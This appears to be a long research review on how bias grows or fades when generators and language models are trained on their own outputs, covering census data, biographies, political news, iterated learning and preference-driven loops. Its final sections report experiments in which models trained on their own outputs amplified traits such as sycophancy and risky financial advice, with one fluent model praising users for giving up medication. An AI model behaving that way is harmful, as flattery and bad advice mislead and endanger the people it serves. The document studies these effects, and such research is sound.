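A generator can represent one group less accurately than another even when it produces both in exactly the right proportions. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) measured this in tables of census records. They consider a generator fair if every group's data loses about the same amount of quality when generated data replaces real data.

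Researchers identified three causes of unequal quality across groups in generated data. A small group gives the generator fewer examples to learn from. A group may also have more complicated relationships between characteristics than a simple generator can represent. Many generators also add random noise to protect privacy, and the same amount of noise distorts a small group's data more.

The census data covered nearly 490,000 people in five American states, with about ten times as many white people as black people. The table shows the average percentage of records that would have to change for the generated data to match the real data on a pair of characteristics. AIM and MST are two generators, run here without privacy noise.

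| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, one model for everyone | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| AIM, one model per group | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| MST, one model for everyone | 7.6 | 6.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| MST, one model per group | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.3 |

With AIM, a separate model cut the error for black men from 12.0 to 3.0 using the same records. About three quarters of the original error therefore came from sharing a model that mostly fitted white people, not from a lack of data on black men. Separate models lost most of this advantage under strong privacy protection, because each had to learn from a smaller and noisier set of records.

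More realistic data did not always lead to better predictions. Andrey and colleagues trained classifiers on the generated records to predict income and compared their AUC with that of classifiers trained on real records. When each group had its own MST model, the generated records for black men became much more realistic, but the AUC loss for that group doubled from 8 to 16 points. A developer would therefore need to check each group's results on the task the data will be used for.

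### Using generated data to balance groups

Developers can also generate extra examples of a small group on purpose. In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) worked out when this narrows the equal opportunity gap. They divided the data into four cells, one for each combination of group and correct label, and generated examples until every cell was as large as the largest.

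Suppose half of group A and 20% of group B are qualified for a loan. To give group B the same qualified share as group A, the lender needs four times as many examples of qualified people in group B. Some applicants have features that suggest a 25% chance of being qualified, or odds of 1 to 3. If all the qualified people with those features belong to group B, the odds rise to 4 to 3, or 57%, and the model now approves these applicants. If none of them belong to group B, the odds stay the same. The extra examples therefore help most where qualified members of group B differ from those of group A.

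Generated examples are imperfect, however. Under certain conditions, Ma and colleagues prove that full balancing narrows the gap by at least

G − C√ε

where G is a lower bound on the gain from perfectly realistic examples and C is a constant that depends on the data. The generator error ε gives more weight to cells that need more generated data. In one of their simulations, the four cells start with 2,000, 3,000, 1,000 and 3,000 examples, so full balancing adds 1,000 to the first and 2,000 to the third. If the generators' errors for these two cells are 5% and 20%, then

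ε = (1,000 × 5% + 2,000 × 20%) / 12,000 = 3.75%

The smallest cell contributes most of the error, because it needs the most generated data and gives its generator the fewest real examples.

In simulations, full balancing with generated examples usually reduced the gap more than giving existing examples extra weight. The results became unstable when a group or cell had only a few dozen real examples. Even perfect balancing can leave a gap, because it equalises the number of examples in each cell but not how easy they are to recognise. Ma and colleagues therefore propose trying different amounts of generated data in each cell to find the mix with the smallest gap on real validation data, without losing more than a set amount of accuracy.

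The theory covers generators trained on real examples and used once. If a developer retrained the generators on their own output, ε could grow each round and would tend to grow fastest in the cells that depend most on generated data.

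## Social bias in language models retrained on generated text, 2024 onward

Developers who collect text from the web also collect some written by language models, just as they collect generated pictures. Most early studies of training on such text measured whether text quality declined. Since 2024, several teams have also tracked social or political bias from one round of text generation to the next, with mixed results. They mostly used small models because every round requires new text and often another training run.

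### Political slant in news text

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, retrained GPT-2 on its own news writing. They first trained the model on 1,518 articles on American politics, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then cut each article into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after every block. Together, the continuations formed 1,518 new articles, which became the training data for the next round. They ran ten rounds, using the original articles as prompts each time.

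A separate classifier judged whether each generated article leaned left, centre or right. Much of the slant existed before any feedback. The original GPT-2, with no training on these articles, produced 46.8% right-leaning continuations and only about 5% left-leaning ones from balanced prompts. Training on the real articles raised the right-leaning share to 54.5%. After the second round of retraining on generated articles, the rightward slant grew significantly.

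The main experiment used deterministic generation, where the model always picks the most likely next token. Taori and Hashimoto had found that beam search, which also favours likely text, causes more drift than sampling. But the generation method can't fully explain the rise in the right-leaning share, because the share also rose after the second round with beam search and with nucleus sampling.

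The classifier is a bigger problem. It recognised the slant of human articles well, scoring 0.92 out of 1, but the generated articles soon stopped resembling human ones. One fourth-round article repeatedly called the president "a man of action" and credited Barack Obama with suspending entry from seven majority-Muslim countries. The classifier rated it right-leaning with 99.5% confidence. By the tenth round, the same article was mostly the words "the president" repeated, and the classifier still gave it a 58% chance of being right-leaning. Some of the measured shift may therefore reflect how the classifier scores broken text.

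Political slant also differs from unequal treatment of groups of people. A model can write right-leaning news without treating women or speakers of a particular dialect any worse, so this experiment shows at most that a tendency can grow through retraining.

Wang and colleagues argue that this growth in bias doesn't depend on the sampling errors behind much of model collapse. In a simulation, they estimated a hump-shaped distribution with a true mean of 0.5, but gave more weight to data to which an earlier, biased model assigned higher probability. In later rounds, the weights came from the latest estimate, so each round in effect squared the previous distribution. With unlimited data, the estimated mean would be 0.571 at first, then 0.583 and 0.591, approaching 0.6. Without the weights, the estimates stayed close to the true distribution. This shows that bias can grow without sampling error,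 but the weighting rule itself causes the growth, and training a language model may not work the same way.

Wang and colleagues changed their assessment of the remedies between versions of their paper. In the first version, adding a random 10% of the real articles to each round, or keeping all earlier data, prevented both the rightward drift and the decline in quality. Training for five times as long, the overfitting remedy from Taori and Hashimoto, slowed the drift only in early rounds and made the text worse. In the version published in December 2025, they conclude that bias can keep growing even when a remedy limits model collapse.

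This conclusion fits another result from the first version. Across 66 versions of GPT-2, the weights of 553 neurons changed along with the right-leaning share, but only one neuron's weights changed with text quality. This suggests that bias and quality have different causes inside the model, though the evidence is correlational and comes from only six chains.

Retraining can also moderate political text. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), models trained repeatedly on tweets by American senators and on their own imitations of those tweets gradually became more neutral. The shift was larger when the original tweets were more extreme, whether they leaned left or right.

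### Biographies of men and women

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* provides more direct evidence about gaps between groups. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, on 27,752 real biographies from the Bias in Bios collection. Each of 28 professions had the same number of biographies, but the numbers of men and women were unequal. The model then generated a new set of biographies for each of five further rounds.

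The researchers compared two ways of generating the text. In one, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so nearly half of the average finished text was human-written. In the other, known as few-shot prompting, the model saw three real biographies from a profession and wrote a complete new one. For each method, they ran one chain with continued training and one with restarted training. A fifth chain trained repeatedly on the original human-written text.

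To measure bias, they gave the model real biographies it hadn't trained on and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a fixed alternative, such as paralegal for an attorney. The results give an equal opportunity gap between men and women for each profession. The paper describes its overall score as the average of the squared gaps, but the published figures are the square root of that average.

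Squaring the gaps gives large ones extra influence. A list of 25 professions would score 10 if every profession had a gap of 10 points, or if one had a gap of 50 points and the other 24 had none.

| Training text and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued real openings, continued training | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
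| Continued real openings, restarted training | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Few-shot prompts, continued training | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Few-shot prompts, restarted training | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |
| Human text only, continued training | 13.18 | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | |

All 20 scores after training on generated text are higher than every score with human text only, which is good evidence that generated text made the model less fair. The evidence that the model became less fair with each round is weaker. Averaged over the four chains, the score rose from 13.2 to 16.5 in the first round, but only to 17.4 over the next four rounds. In the chain with real openings and restarted training, the score hardly changed between the first round and the last.

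Proskurina and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so it is hard to tell a trend from chance. Some gaps changed erratically. In the first chain in the table, the gap for physicians jumped from 5 points to 44 in the fourth round, then fell to 12 in the fifth. The gap for fashion models went from 21 points in favour of women in the fourth round to 24 points in favour of men in the fifth.

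A few professions had a large effect on the overall score. The next table covers the chain that used continued training and completed real openings. A positive number means the model recognised men in the profession more often than women.

| Correct profession | Alternative offered | Gap at the start | Gap after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | Paralegal | 20.5 | 49.0 |
| Nurse | Physician | −8.8 | −42.8 |
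| Filmmaker | Photographer | −2.6 | −28.7 |
| Professor | Teacher | 21.7 | 31.2 |
| Pastor | Teacher | 43.8 | 42.3 |
| Interior designer | Architect | −30.1 | −20.7 |

The changes for attorneys and nurses follow gender stereotypes. The model increasingly mistook female attorneys for paralegals and male nurses for physicians, relative to their colleagues of the other gender. These two professions account for about two thirds of the growth in the average squared gap. Without them, the overall score would have risen from 13.0 to 15.6.

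The score can also stay nearly the same while the gaps for individual occupations change substantially. With few-shot prompts and continued training, the score ended at 13.45, close to where it began, but the gap for attorneys disappeared, the gap for personal trainers grew from 5 to 32 points in favour of men, and the gap for schoolteachers grew from 1 to 25 points in favour of women.

### Whether fairness fails before quality

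The paper's central claim is that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear, a pattern it calls fairness collapse. If so, a model could become much less fair while still passing developers' ordinary quality checks. The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim.

The paper measures quality partly by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. In the first chain in the results table, perplexity fell from 16.07 to 10.55 over the five rounds, but the researchers calculated it on each round's own training text. Generated text is often repetitive and therefore easy to predict, so perplexity can improve as the text gets worse. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, perplexity fell from 6.68 to 3.17 between the first model and the fifth round, while the text became less coherent.

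MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is a better check. In the same chain of biographies, the first round raised the bias score by 2.7 points and barely changed the MMLU score, which is consistent with the claim. But the largest increase in bias came in the fourth round, after the MMLU score had dropped from 42.1% to 35.5%. The text was also deteriorating. One fourth-round biography of a dietitian ended with an invitation to visit a website, followed by "Continue reading" twice.

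The MMLU score also fell in the chain trained only on human text, which suggests that most of the decline came from repeated training on short biographies rather than from generated text.

| After five training runs | Bias score | MMLU | Correct professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text every time | 12.57 | 34.6% | 74.3% |
| Human text once, then four rounds of continued real openings | 20.37 | 33.8% | 81.9% |

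The two models had about the same general knowledge. The one trained on generated text was better at identifying professions but considerably less fair. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred it. This comparison is stronger evidence than the order in which the scores changed, although it includes only one run of each kind and uses the round with the highest bias score.

With few-shot prompts and continued training, the relationship reversed. The MMLU score fell to 24.6%, about what random guessing would achieve on four-option questions, and accuracy on professions fell from 80.1% to 71.7%. The bias score fell in the same rounds. As with the digit classifiers that Wyllie and colleagues studied, a model may look fairer partly because it is getting worse for everyone.

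Other measures of bias gave mixed results. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to a nearly identical one without the stereotype. In the first chain, this happened in 57.8% of pairs at the start, 61.3% after one round and 55.6% after five. The score on SoFA, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the same stereotype for different groups, doubled from 0.509 to 1.020. The paper gives no SoFA scores for the chain trained only on human text, so repeated training alone may explain part of that increase.

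The paper does compare generated text with human text on another measure, the average difference in how well the model predicts biographies of women and men. That difference grew from 0.093 to 0.106 with generated text and to 0.103 with human text, so repeated training alone could account for about three quarters of the increase.

### Adding generated text to real text

Developers often enlarge small data sets with generated examples. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when those examples are biased. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,600 biographies from six professions, varying the share written by the model itself from 0% to 50%.

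The instructions for generating the biographies varied. Some named a gender, some gave only a first name, and others described two colleagues and called for a biography of the outstanding one. Neutral instructions specified only a profession, such as dentist. In a single round, every version made the trained model better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. Instructions that compared two people lowered accuracy for women the most.

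The neutral version shows that a larger share of the data doesn't guarantee better treatment. Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for every profession, including software engineer and professor, except architect. It still became less accurate for women after training on them. The content of the biographies evidently matters as well as the number about women.

Li and colleagues then repeated the process for up to five rounds, mixing new real biographies with neutral generated ones in equal parts. They asked each model to recommend a salary for the subject of a real biography, and to choose one of eight candidates who differed only in their names. The names were typical of men and women from Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish cultures.

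Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women over the rounds. The model also chose candidates with Arabic names less and less often and those with Spanish names more often. The decrease for Arabic names was statistically significant (p = 0.0035), and the increase for Spanish names was just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.0506). The model also became less accurate at identifying the professions of both men and women.

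These gaps grew even though half of the data in each round was real. A constant supply of real data can limit how far bias grows, as it does for model-written labels, but five rounds may be too few to reach that limit. The salary gap in any one round could also partly reflect differences other than gender between the real biographies of men and women, although those differences don't explain why the gap widened.

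The direction of the change depended on the model, even with the same data and tasks. In single-round tests, adding generated biographies led four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to raise their recommended salaries more for men than for women, and the gap was generally wider in the larger models. The Qwen3 models also chose fewer women for jobs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and GPT-4o-mini moved in the opposite direction on both tasks. After training on 89,600 biographies, half of them generated, GPT-4o-mini recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women.

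In a study of culture, Li and colleagues trained Llama on survey questions about values and politics, with some of the answers generated, and tested it in one round on tasks such as detecting insults and hate speech. When 10% or 20% of the answers were generated, the model generally got better at detecting offensive language, hate speech and spam in all four cultures. Performance fell at detecting bias or insults against particular groups, and it fell further as the generated share grew.

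When 20% or 50% of the training data was generated, the model's stories also used more negative adjectives for characters with Arabic names. Characters with Spanish names received fewer at every percentage. Llama's survey answers differed more from those of real Arabic and Chinese respondents than from those of Portuguese and Spanish respondents. This may have contributed to the problem, since the generated answers became training data.

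No single remedy worked in every case. Prefacing each generated text with a warning that it might be biased helped most when the model had to identify professions. Removing names, pronouns and cultural labels worked best when little of the data was generated. A third method penalised differences between the model's internal representations of real and generated text. It was the most effective for hiring and salaries, but worked less well when half of the data was generated.

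### Feeding a model its own prompts

A feedback loop can also run without retraining. Developers sometimes start with a few instructions, ask a model to write similar ones, then use those to produce more. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, tested this with Gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google. Each instruction, such as a request to describe a nurse's responsibilities, led to five new ones, so 50 instructions became 250, then 1,250, then 6,250 over three rounds.

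The researchers began with sets of instructions with low, medium and high gender bias and used two main measures. The first converts each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An instruction counts as biased if its embedding is much closer to the average for male-associated jobs than to the average for female-associated jobs, or the reverse. The second measure is the share of instructions mentioning gender that contain an explicit stereotype, such as "she" with "nurse".

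| Starting bias | Embedding measure, start | After three rounds | Explicit stereotypes, start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.200 | 0.342 |
| Medium | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.467 | 0.579 |
| High | 0.273 | 0.203 | 0.542 | 0.535 |

On the embedding measure, bias rose in the low-bias set and fell in the sets that started higher. Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model has a natural level of bias, between 0.11 and 0.13, to which every set converges. The table only partly supports this. The high-bias set had fallen only to 0.203 after three rounds, and it is not known where it would have stopped. The rise in the low-bias set is also small, from 0.080, which corresponds to 4 of the 50 instructions, to 0.109, which would correspond to between 5 and 6.

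Explicit stereotypes, by contrast, became more common in the low- and medium-bias sets and hardly changed in the high-bias set. These numbers could also be converging, but towards a level above 0.5. In the medium-bias set, explicit stereotypes rose by 24% while the other measure fell by 26%, so whether the loop reduced or increased bias there depends on the measure used.

The most successful remedy the study tested was to pair each gendered instruction with its opposite, such as a request about a male nurse with one about a female nurse. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from an instruction's embedding whether it was associated with men or women, then calculated the difference between the two probabilities. Gender-swapping reduced this difference from 0.207 to 0.018 on average, or by 91%. Adding the same number of neutral instructions didn't help, so the improvement did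 not come from having more data.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because swapping produces equal numbers of male and female examples, so a classifier trained on them will tend to give both genders similar probabilities, whatever the instructions say about either gender. Without any remedy, the score was 0.424 for the low-bias set and 0.057 for the high-bias set, the opposite of what a good measure of stereotyping should show. The score may therefore mostly reflect the number of examples of each gender.

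Bias scores on the embedding measure were somewhat higher with gender-swapping than with no remedy, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.80). The differences for removing stereotyped instructions (p = 0.81) and adding neutral ones (p = 0.39) were not significant either. The study reports no significance test for the 91% reduction.

### Comparison of the experiments

The table lists the direction of change on each study's main measures. The single-round results from Li and colleagues show how models differ, but not whether their bias would keep growing.

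| Study | Model | Data | Rounds | Measure | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 | Its own continuations of political news | 10 | Share of right-leaning articles | Up after round 2 (54.5% at the start) |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, continued training | Continued openings of real biographies | 5 | Equal opportunity score | Up, from 13.18 to 19.38 |
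| | Qwen2.5-0.5B, restarted training | Continued openings of real biographies | 5 | Equal opportunity score | Up in round 1, then no clear trend |
| | Qwen2.5-0.5B, continued training | Biographies from few-shot prompts | 5 | Equal opportunity score | Up to 18.82, then down to 13.45 |
| | Qwen2.5-0.5B, restarted training | Biographies from few-shot prompts | 5 | Equal opportunity score | Up, from 13.18 to 18.90 |
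| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Half real, half generated biographies | Up to 5 | Salary gap between men and women | Wider |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Half real, half generated biographies | Up to 5 | Share of chosen candidates with Arabic names | Down |
| | Qwen3, 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | Half real, half generated biographies | 1 | Recommended salaries | Shift in favour of men |
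| | GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Half real, half generated biographies | 1 | Recommended salaries | Shift in favour of women |
| Kattamuri and colleagues | Gemma-2-2b-it, no retraining | Its own instructions | 3 | Embedding measure of gender bias | Low bias up, medium and high bias down |
| | Gemma-2-2b-it, no retraining | Its own instructions | 3 | Explicit gender stereotypes | Low and medium bias up, high bias almost unchanged |

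## Why some chains of language models amplify a tendency and others do not

A theory from the study of human language helps explain these mixed results. In iterated learning, each person learns a language from sentences the previous learner produced, then produces sentences for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up. Their learners share a prior, the probability they give each possible language before hearing anything. Each learner uses Bayes' rule to update the prior on what the previous learner said, then chooses a language to speak.

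One of their examples has only two languages, and the prior gives the first a probability of 60%. Each language has a single word, which speakers say for some objects and not for others, and the two languages agree on half of all objects. A learner watches a speaker respond to one object, and speakers make a mistake 5% of the time. If the languages agree on the object, the probability of the first language stays at 60%. If they disagree, a response that fits the first language raises its probability to 97%, and one that fits the second lowers it to 7%.

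Some learners sample from these probabilities, so a learner who gives the first language a probability of 60% speaks it 60% of the time. Others maximise, always speaking the more probable language. The table shows the probability that a learner speaks the first language.

| | Sampling, first speaker used language 1 | Sampling, first speaker used language 2 | Maximising, first speaker used language 1 | Maximising, first speaker used language 2 |
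|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next learner | 76.1% | 35.9% | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| Third learner | 62.6% | 56.1% | 95.9% | 86.8% |
| Long run | 60% | 60% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

Chains of samplers always settle at the prior. The prior influences every learner, while the first speaker's language enters the chain only once and its influence fades with each learner. The chain stops moving at 60% because learners then hear exactly the mix of responses their prior leads them to expect, and on average such responses don't change their beliefs.

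Learners who maximise exaggerate the prior, because half of the responses are uninformative and every learner who hears one picks the first language. A prior of 51% would lead to the same 95.5%, so even a slight leaning can dominate. The exaggeration is weaker when the data are more informative. If the languages agreed about only a tenth of the objects, the long-run figure would be 76%. For learners who sample, more informative data slow the drift but don't change where it ends.

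An experiment by Kalish (2007) with human learners confirmed that chains drift towards the learners' own biases. Each participant learned how one quantity depended on another from the previous person's answers. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that the answers came to follow a rising straight line within four generations, whatever the first person had seen.

### Language models as learners

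In 2024, Ren, Guo and colleagues applied the theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They proved that if all the learners share a prior and always choose the most probable hypothesis, the chain ends with a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. They argue that a language model behaves roughly like such a learner when it picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Two of their three experiments therefore involved no retraining.

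In the first, models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku had to work out which of five objects could switch on a light. In each round, a model saw a few examples, wrote down a rule and used it to produce examples for the next round. To create a bias, the researchers named one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The true rule did not determine whether the screen affected the light. When the examples gave only weak evidence, the model still became almost certain, in five of six versions of the prompt, that the screen had no effect.

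Checking the rules for accuracy did not remove this leaning, because a filter for correctness can't correct a bias when biased and unbiased answers are both correct. In a further test, the researchers chose eight starting examples that fitted two rules equally well, one with the leaning and one without. Requiring the model to revise any rule that failed on these examples raised the average number that Claude 3 Haiku's final rules explained from 6.4 to 7.5. But 90% of its chains ended with the leaning with or without this requirement, and in the other three models the requirement made the leaning more common.

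In the second experiment, a model invented acronyms, starting from 20 examples. Language models tend to favour common words, so the researchers counted how many acronyms spelled a common word.

| Acronyms spelling common words at the start | At the end, no filter | At the end, only unusual acronyms passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.8% | 21.9% |
| 20% | 93.5% | 25.0% |
| 30% | 92.5% | 45.0% |
| 40% | 97.5% | 33.8% |
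| 50% | 96.3% | 50.0% |

The preference for common words grew from every starting point. Passing on only unusual acronyms reduced this growth in all five cases but didn't always stop it.

The third experiment retrained Llama-2-7B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. In each round, the model wrote several answers and another model picked the most and least helpful. The answers kept getting longer. Instructing the judging model to prefer concise answers slowed this growth while keeping the answers helpful, but a stronger instruction made them much less helpful. This experiment is weaker evidence for the pull of a prior, because the judge may itself have favoured long answers.

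Guo and colleagues tested the theory on ordinary retraining by training LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each on its own output, for ten rounds, restarting from the original model each time. Regular verb forms displaced irregular ones in English, German and Turkish, and rare forms disappeared first. This pattern closely matched data from people. Restarting therefore does not prevent amplification when the original model already has the tendency.

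The researchers also scored how consistently the text expressed similar meanings with similar grammar. This score rose to a peak of 0.47 in the third round and fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a study that stopped after three rounds would have found only the rise. Keeping the 70% of passages that a larger model judged best at conveying their content sustained the score, but keeping a random 70% did not.

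### A pull towards the model's own gap

The theory implies that a chain can become more or less fair, depending on whether the model's own leaning is fairer than the data. In the invented example below, that leaning corresponds to a gap of 10 points. Each round, the new model's gap is 80% of the gap in its data plus 20% of that 10-point gap.

| Gap in the original human data | First model | Tenth model, no further human data | Long run, half of each round's data from people |
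|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 26 | 12.1 | 23.3 |
| 10 points | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 points | 3.6 | 9.1 | 4.7 |

Independent human data limit the damage in the bottom row, but in the top row they preserve a large gap that the chain would otherwise have narrowed. They keep a model's behavior close to that of the people who produced them, which helps only if those people are fairer than the model.

This pattern fits the retraining on senators' tweets, where text from both parties became more neutral. It also fits the biased instructions, whose embedding scores rose if they started low and fell if they started high. It fits the political news experiment less well. GPT-2 leaned right at the start, but its chain moved even further right, so something must have exaggerated the original leaning.

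A language model can develop a bias that does not come from prejudice in its training text. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* cites research in which models developed biases towards invented social groups, about which no stereotypes existed, even though the candidates' quality was carefully controlled. Cleaner data would not remove such a bias. Developers could look for it by running two chains from opposite starting points and seeing where they meet, much as Kalish proposed using chains of people to discover human biases.

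### Passing on what people prefer

People rarely put every generated picture or text online. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each request, and users choose one to enlarge. The public data set JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model trains on its predecessor's chosen outputs.

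They give every output x a reward r(x), which represents how much people like it. The probability that someone picks an output from a set is proportional to e^r(x). If the set is very large and the next model learns the chosen outputs perfectly, then

p′(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the current outputs)

where p and p′ are the probabilities that the current and next models produce x. The average is the same for every output, so the odds between two outputs change only by e raised to the difference in their rewards.

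Suppose pictures of group A have a reward 0.2 higher than pictures of group B. This preference is mild, since a person shown one picture of each would pick group A 55% of the time. But the odds that a picture shows group A grow by a factor of e^0.2, or 1.22, in every round. Starting from an even split, they reach e², or 7.4 to 1, after ten rounds, so 88% of the pictures show group A. If group B had started with 5% of the pictures, it would have 0.7% after ten rounds.

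The drift is slower when people choose from fewer pictures.

| Pictures in each set | Group A's share after ten rounds, starting at 50% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 73% |
| 4 | 82% |
| Very many | 88% |

A prior shifts the outputs less as the chain approaches it, but a constant preference keeps shifting them until only the most preferred outputs remain. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r, where r is the reward, rises by an amount that depends on how much the outputs still differ in reward, and that these differences eventually vanish.

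Their result also links this accidental selection to a deliberate kind, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is commonly used to make language models more helpful. This method trains a model to earn a high reward but penalises it for moving away from the original model. With very many candidates, t rounds of picking and retraining have the same effect as one run of this method with a penalty of strength 1/t, so each round lets the model move further from the original.

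Real data can stop the drift, but how far the model drifts first depends on how much of the data is real. In the example with very many candidates, group A's share settles at 55% if half of each round's data is real and evenly split between the groups, and at 79% if only a tenth is. Real data also guarantees the smaller group a minimum share. If half the data is real and group B makes up 5% of that half, its share of all the data cannot fall below 2.5%. The published guarantee that the model stays close to the real data applies only when the chosen outputs make up less than 1/K of each round's data, where K is the number of pictures in a set.

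Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. When the selection favoured airplanes, the generator's output collapsed towards airplanes within ten rounds. In a second experiment, the selection favoured pictures that a classifier could label with confidence, whatever the label. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. This experiment matters more for fairness because its selection rule did not single out any class. Mixing in real photos kept the classes roughly even.

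A quality filter that seems neutral could harm a group of people in the same way, for instance if a filter for clear writing gives lower scores to a dialect. Who does the choosing also matters. Ferbach and colleagues point out that, according to the documentation for one collection of generated pictures with human ratings, the raters were mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

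Later work has relaxed some of the theory's assumptions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a generator when attackers had tampered with the choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) allows for people's preferences changing along with the model, which adds the risk that those preferences drift.

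### Imitating the last model or preferring it

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) made the broadest experimental comparison in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers gave a model one of seven traits by training it on a small set of examples, then trained a chain of successors on the outputs. The traits were mystical bliss, superstitious belief in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA's stock, and misalignment in the form of risky financial advice. None of the traits was a gap between demographic groups.

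GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions for the trait and for coherence, each on a scale from 1 to 100. A chain counted as amplifying if its trait score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than that of the first model with the trait.

| Training method | Starting model in each round | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on the last model's answers | Original model | Rare |
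| Training on documents by the last model | Original model | 12 of 270 trials |
| Training on documents by the last model | Last model | None found |
| Preference training (DPO) | Last model | Common |
| Preference training (DPO) | Original model | Rare |

In supervised training, most traits faded or stayed the same, and small changes could reverse the outcome. Belief in luck grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples and each later round used 30 or 40 answers. With 26 starting examples instead of 24, the belief almost disappeared by the sixth round. Chains were more stable when each round used more answers. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss score hardly changed, and in other runs the trait lasted at least 20 rounds.

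Chains that had amplified a trait seldom did so again when the researchers repeated them with new random choices. When they kept the first model with the trait, 43 of 170 runs amplified the trait, but only 1 of 170 did when they retrained that model too. The second figure understates how often chains amplify traits. Two extra training examples could decide whether a model acquired a trait such as hopelessness, so many of the retrained models had no trait to amplify.

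In the document experiments, the researchers tested bliss, misalignment and pessimism about NVIDIA on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They found 12 cases of amplification, 5 for bliss, 2 for misalignment and 5 for pessimism about NVIDIA. In the clearest cases, the trait grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50. Some of these results survived changes to the training settings, so they were less fragile than those from supervised training.

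Preference training produced a different pattern. In each pair, the preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model, as if users always liked the newer version better. When each round started from the previous round's model, bliss and belief in luck rose strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. The traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back, because the training pushed each model further in the direction of the latest change.

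Imitation training aims to match the previous model, so a perfect imitation shows the trait equally often and an imperfect one usually shows it less. Preference training instead rewards the difference between two models, so the next model can show the trait more often than its predecessor. Suppose 5% of the original model's answers show a trait, and each round of preference training doubles the odds of it. If each round continues from the last model, the trait appears in 9.5% of answers after one round, 63% after five and 98% after ten. If every round restarts from the original model and doubles the original odds, the share stays at 9.5%.

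In the results of Roe and colleagues, a tendency grew steadily only when training continued from the last model and a preference pushed in the same direction every round. Continued training alone was not enough. It did not cause amplification in document training, and supervised training on hopelessness gave much the same mix of results with or without restarts. This agrees with the biography experiments, where neither continued nor restarted training was consistently worse.

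Their advice to restart preference training from the original model is sensible, but it has two limits. First, restarting would not stop the loop that Ferbach and colleagues describe, in which the selected outputs carry the shift into the next round and each model learns them perfectly. Second, restarting returns a model to the leanings it started with. The original models scored only 2 to 5 points for hopelessness and about 20 for sycophancy, so iterated learning predicts that stronger versions of these traits will fade, and that they will fade more slowly with larger samples, as the bliss score did. But every restart would bring back a gender stereotype that was already present in the original model.

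### Traits that grow as the text falls apart

In supervised and document training, amplification generally came with a loss of coherence. The model with the highest luck scores wrote little except emojis associated with good fortune. Models that expressed hopelessness repeated apologies or statements that they had tried everything. So, as with the political news, some of the measured amplification may come from how the judge scored incoherent text.

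Roe and colleagues see this as partial protection, since developers are unlikely to release a model that answers in emojis. Sycophancy was an exception, because in some supervised chains the model stayed superficially fluent while praising users for plans such as giving up their medication.

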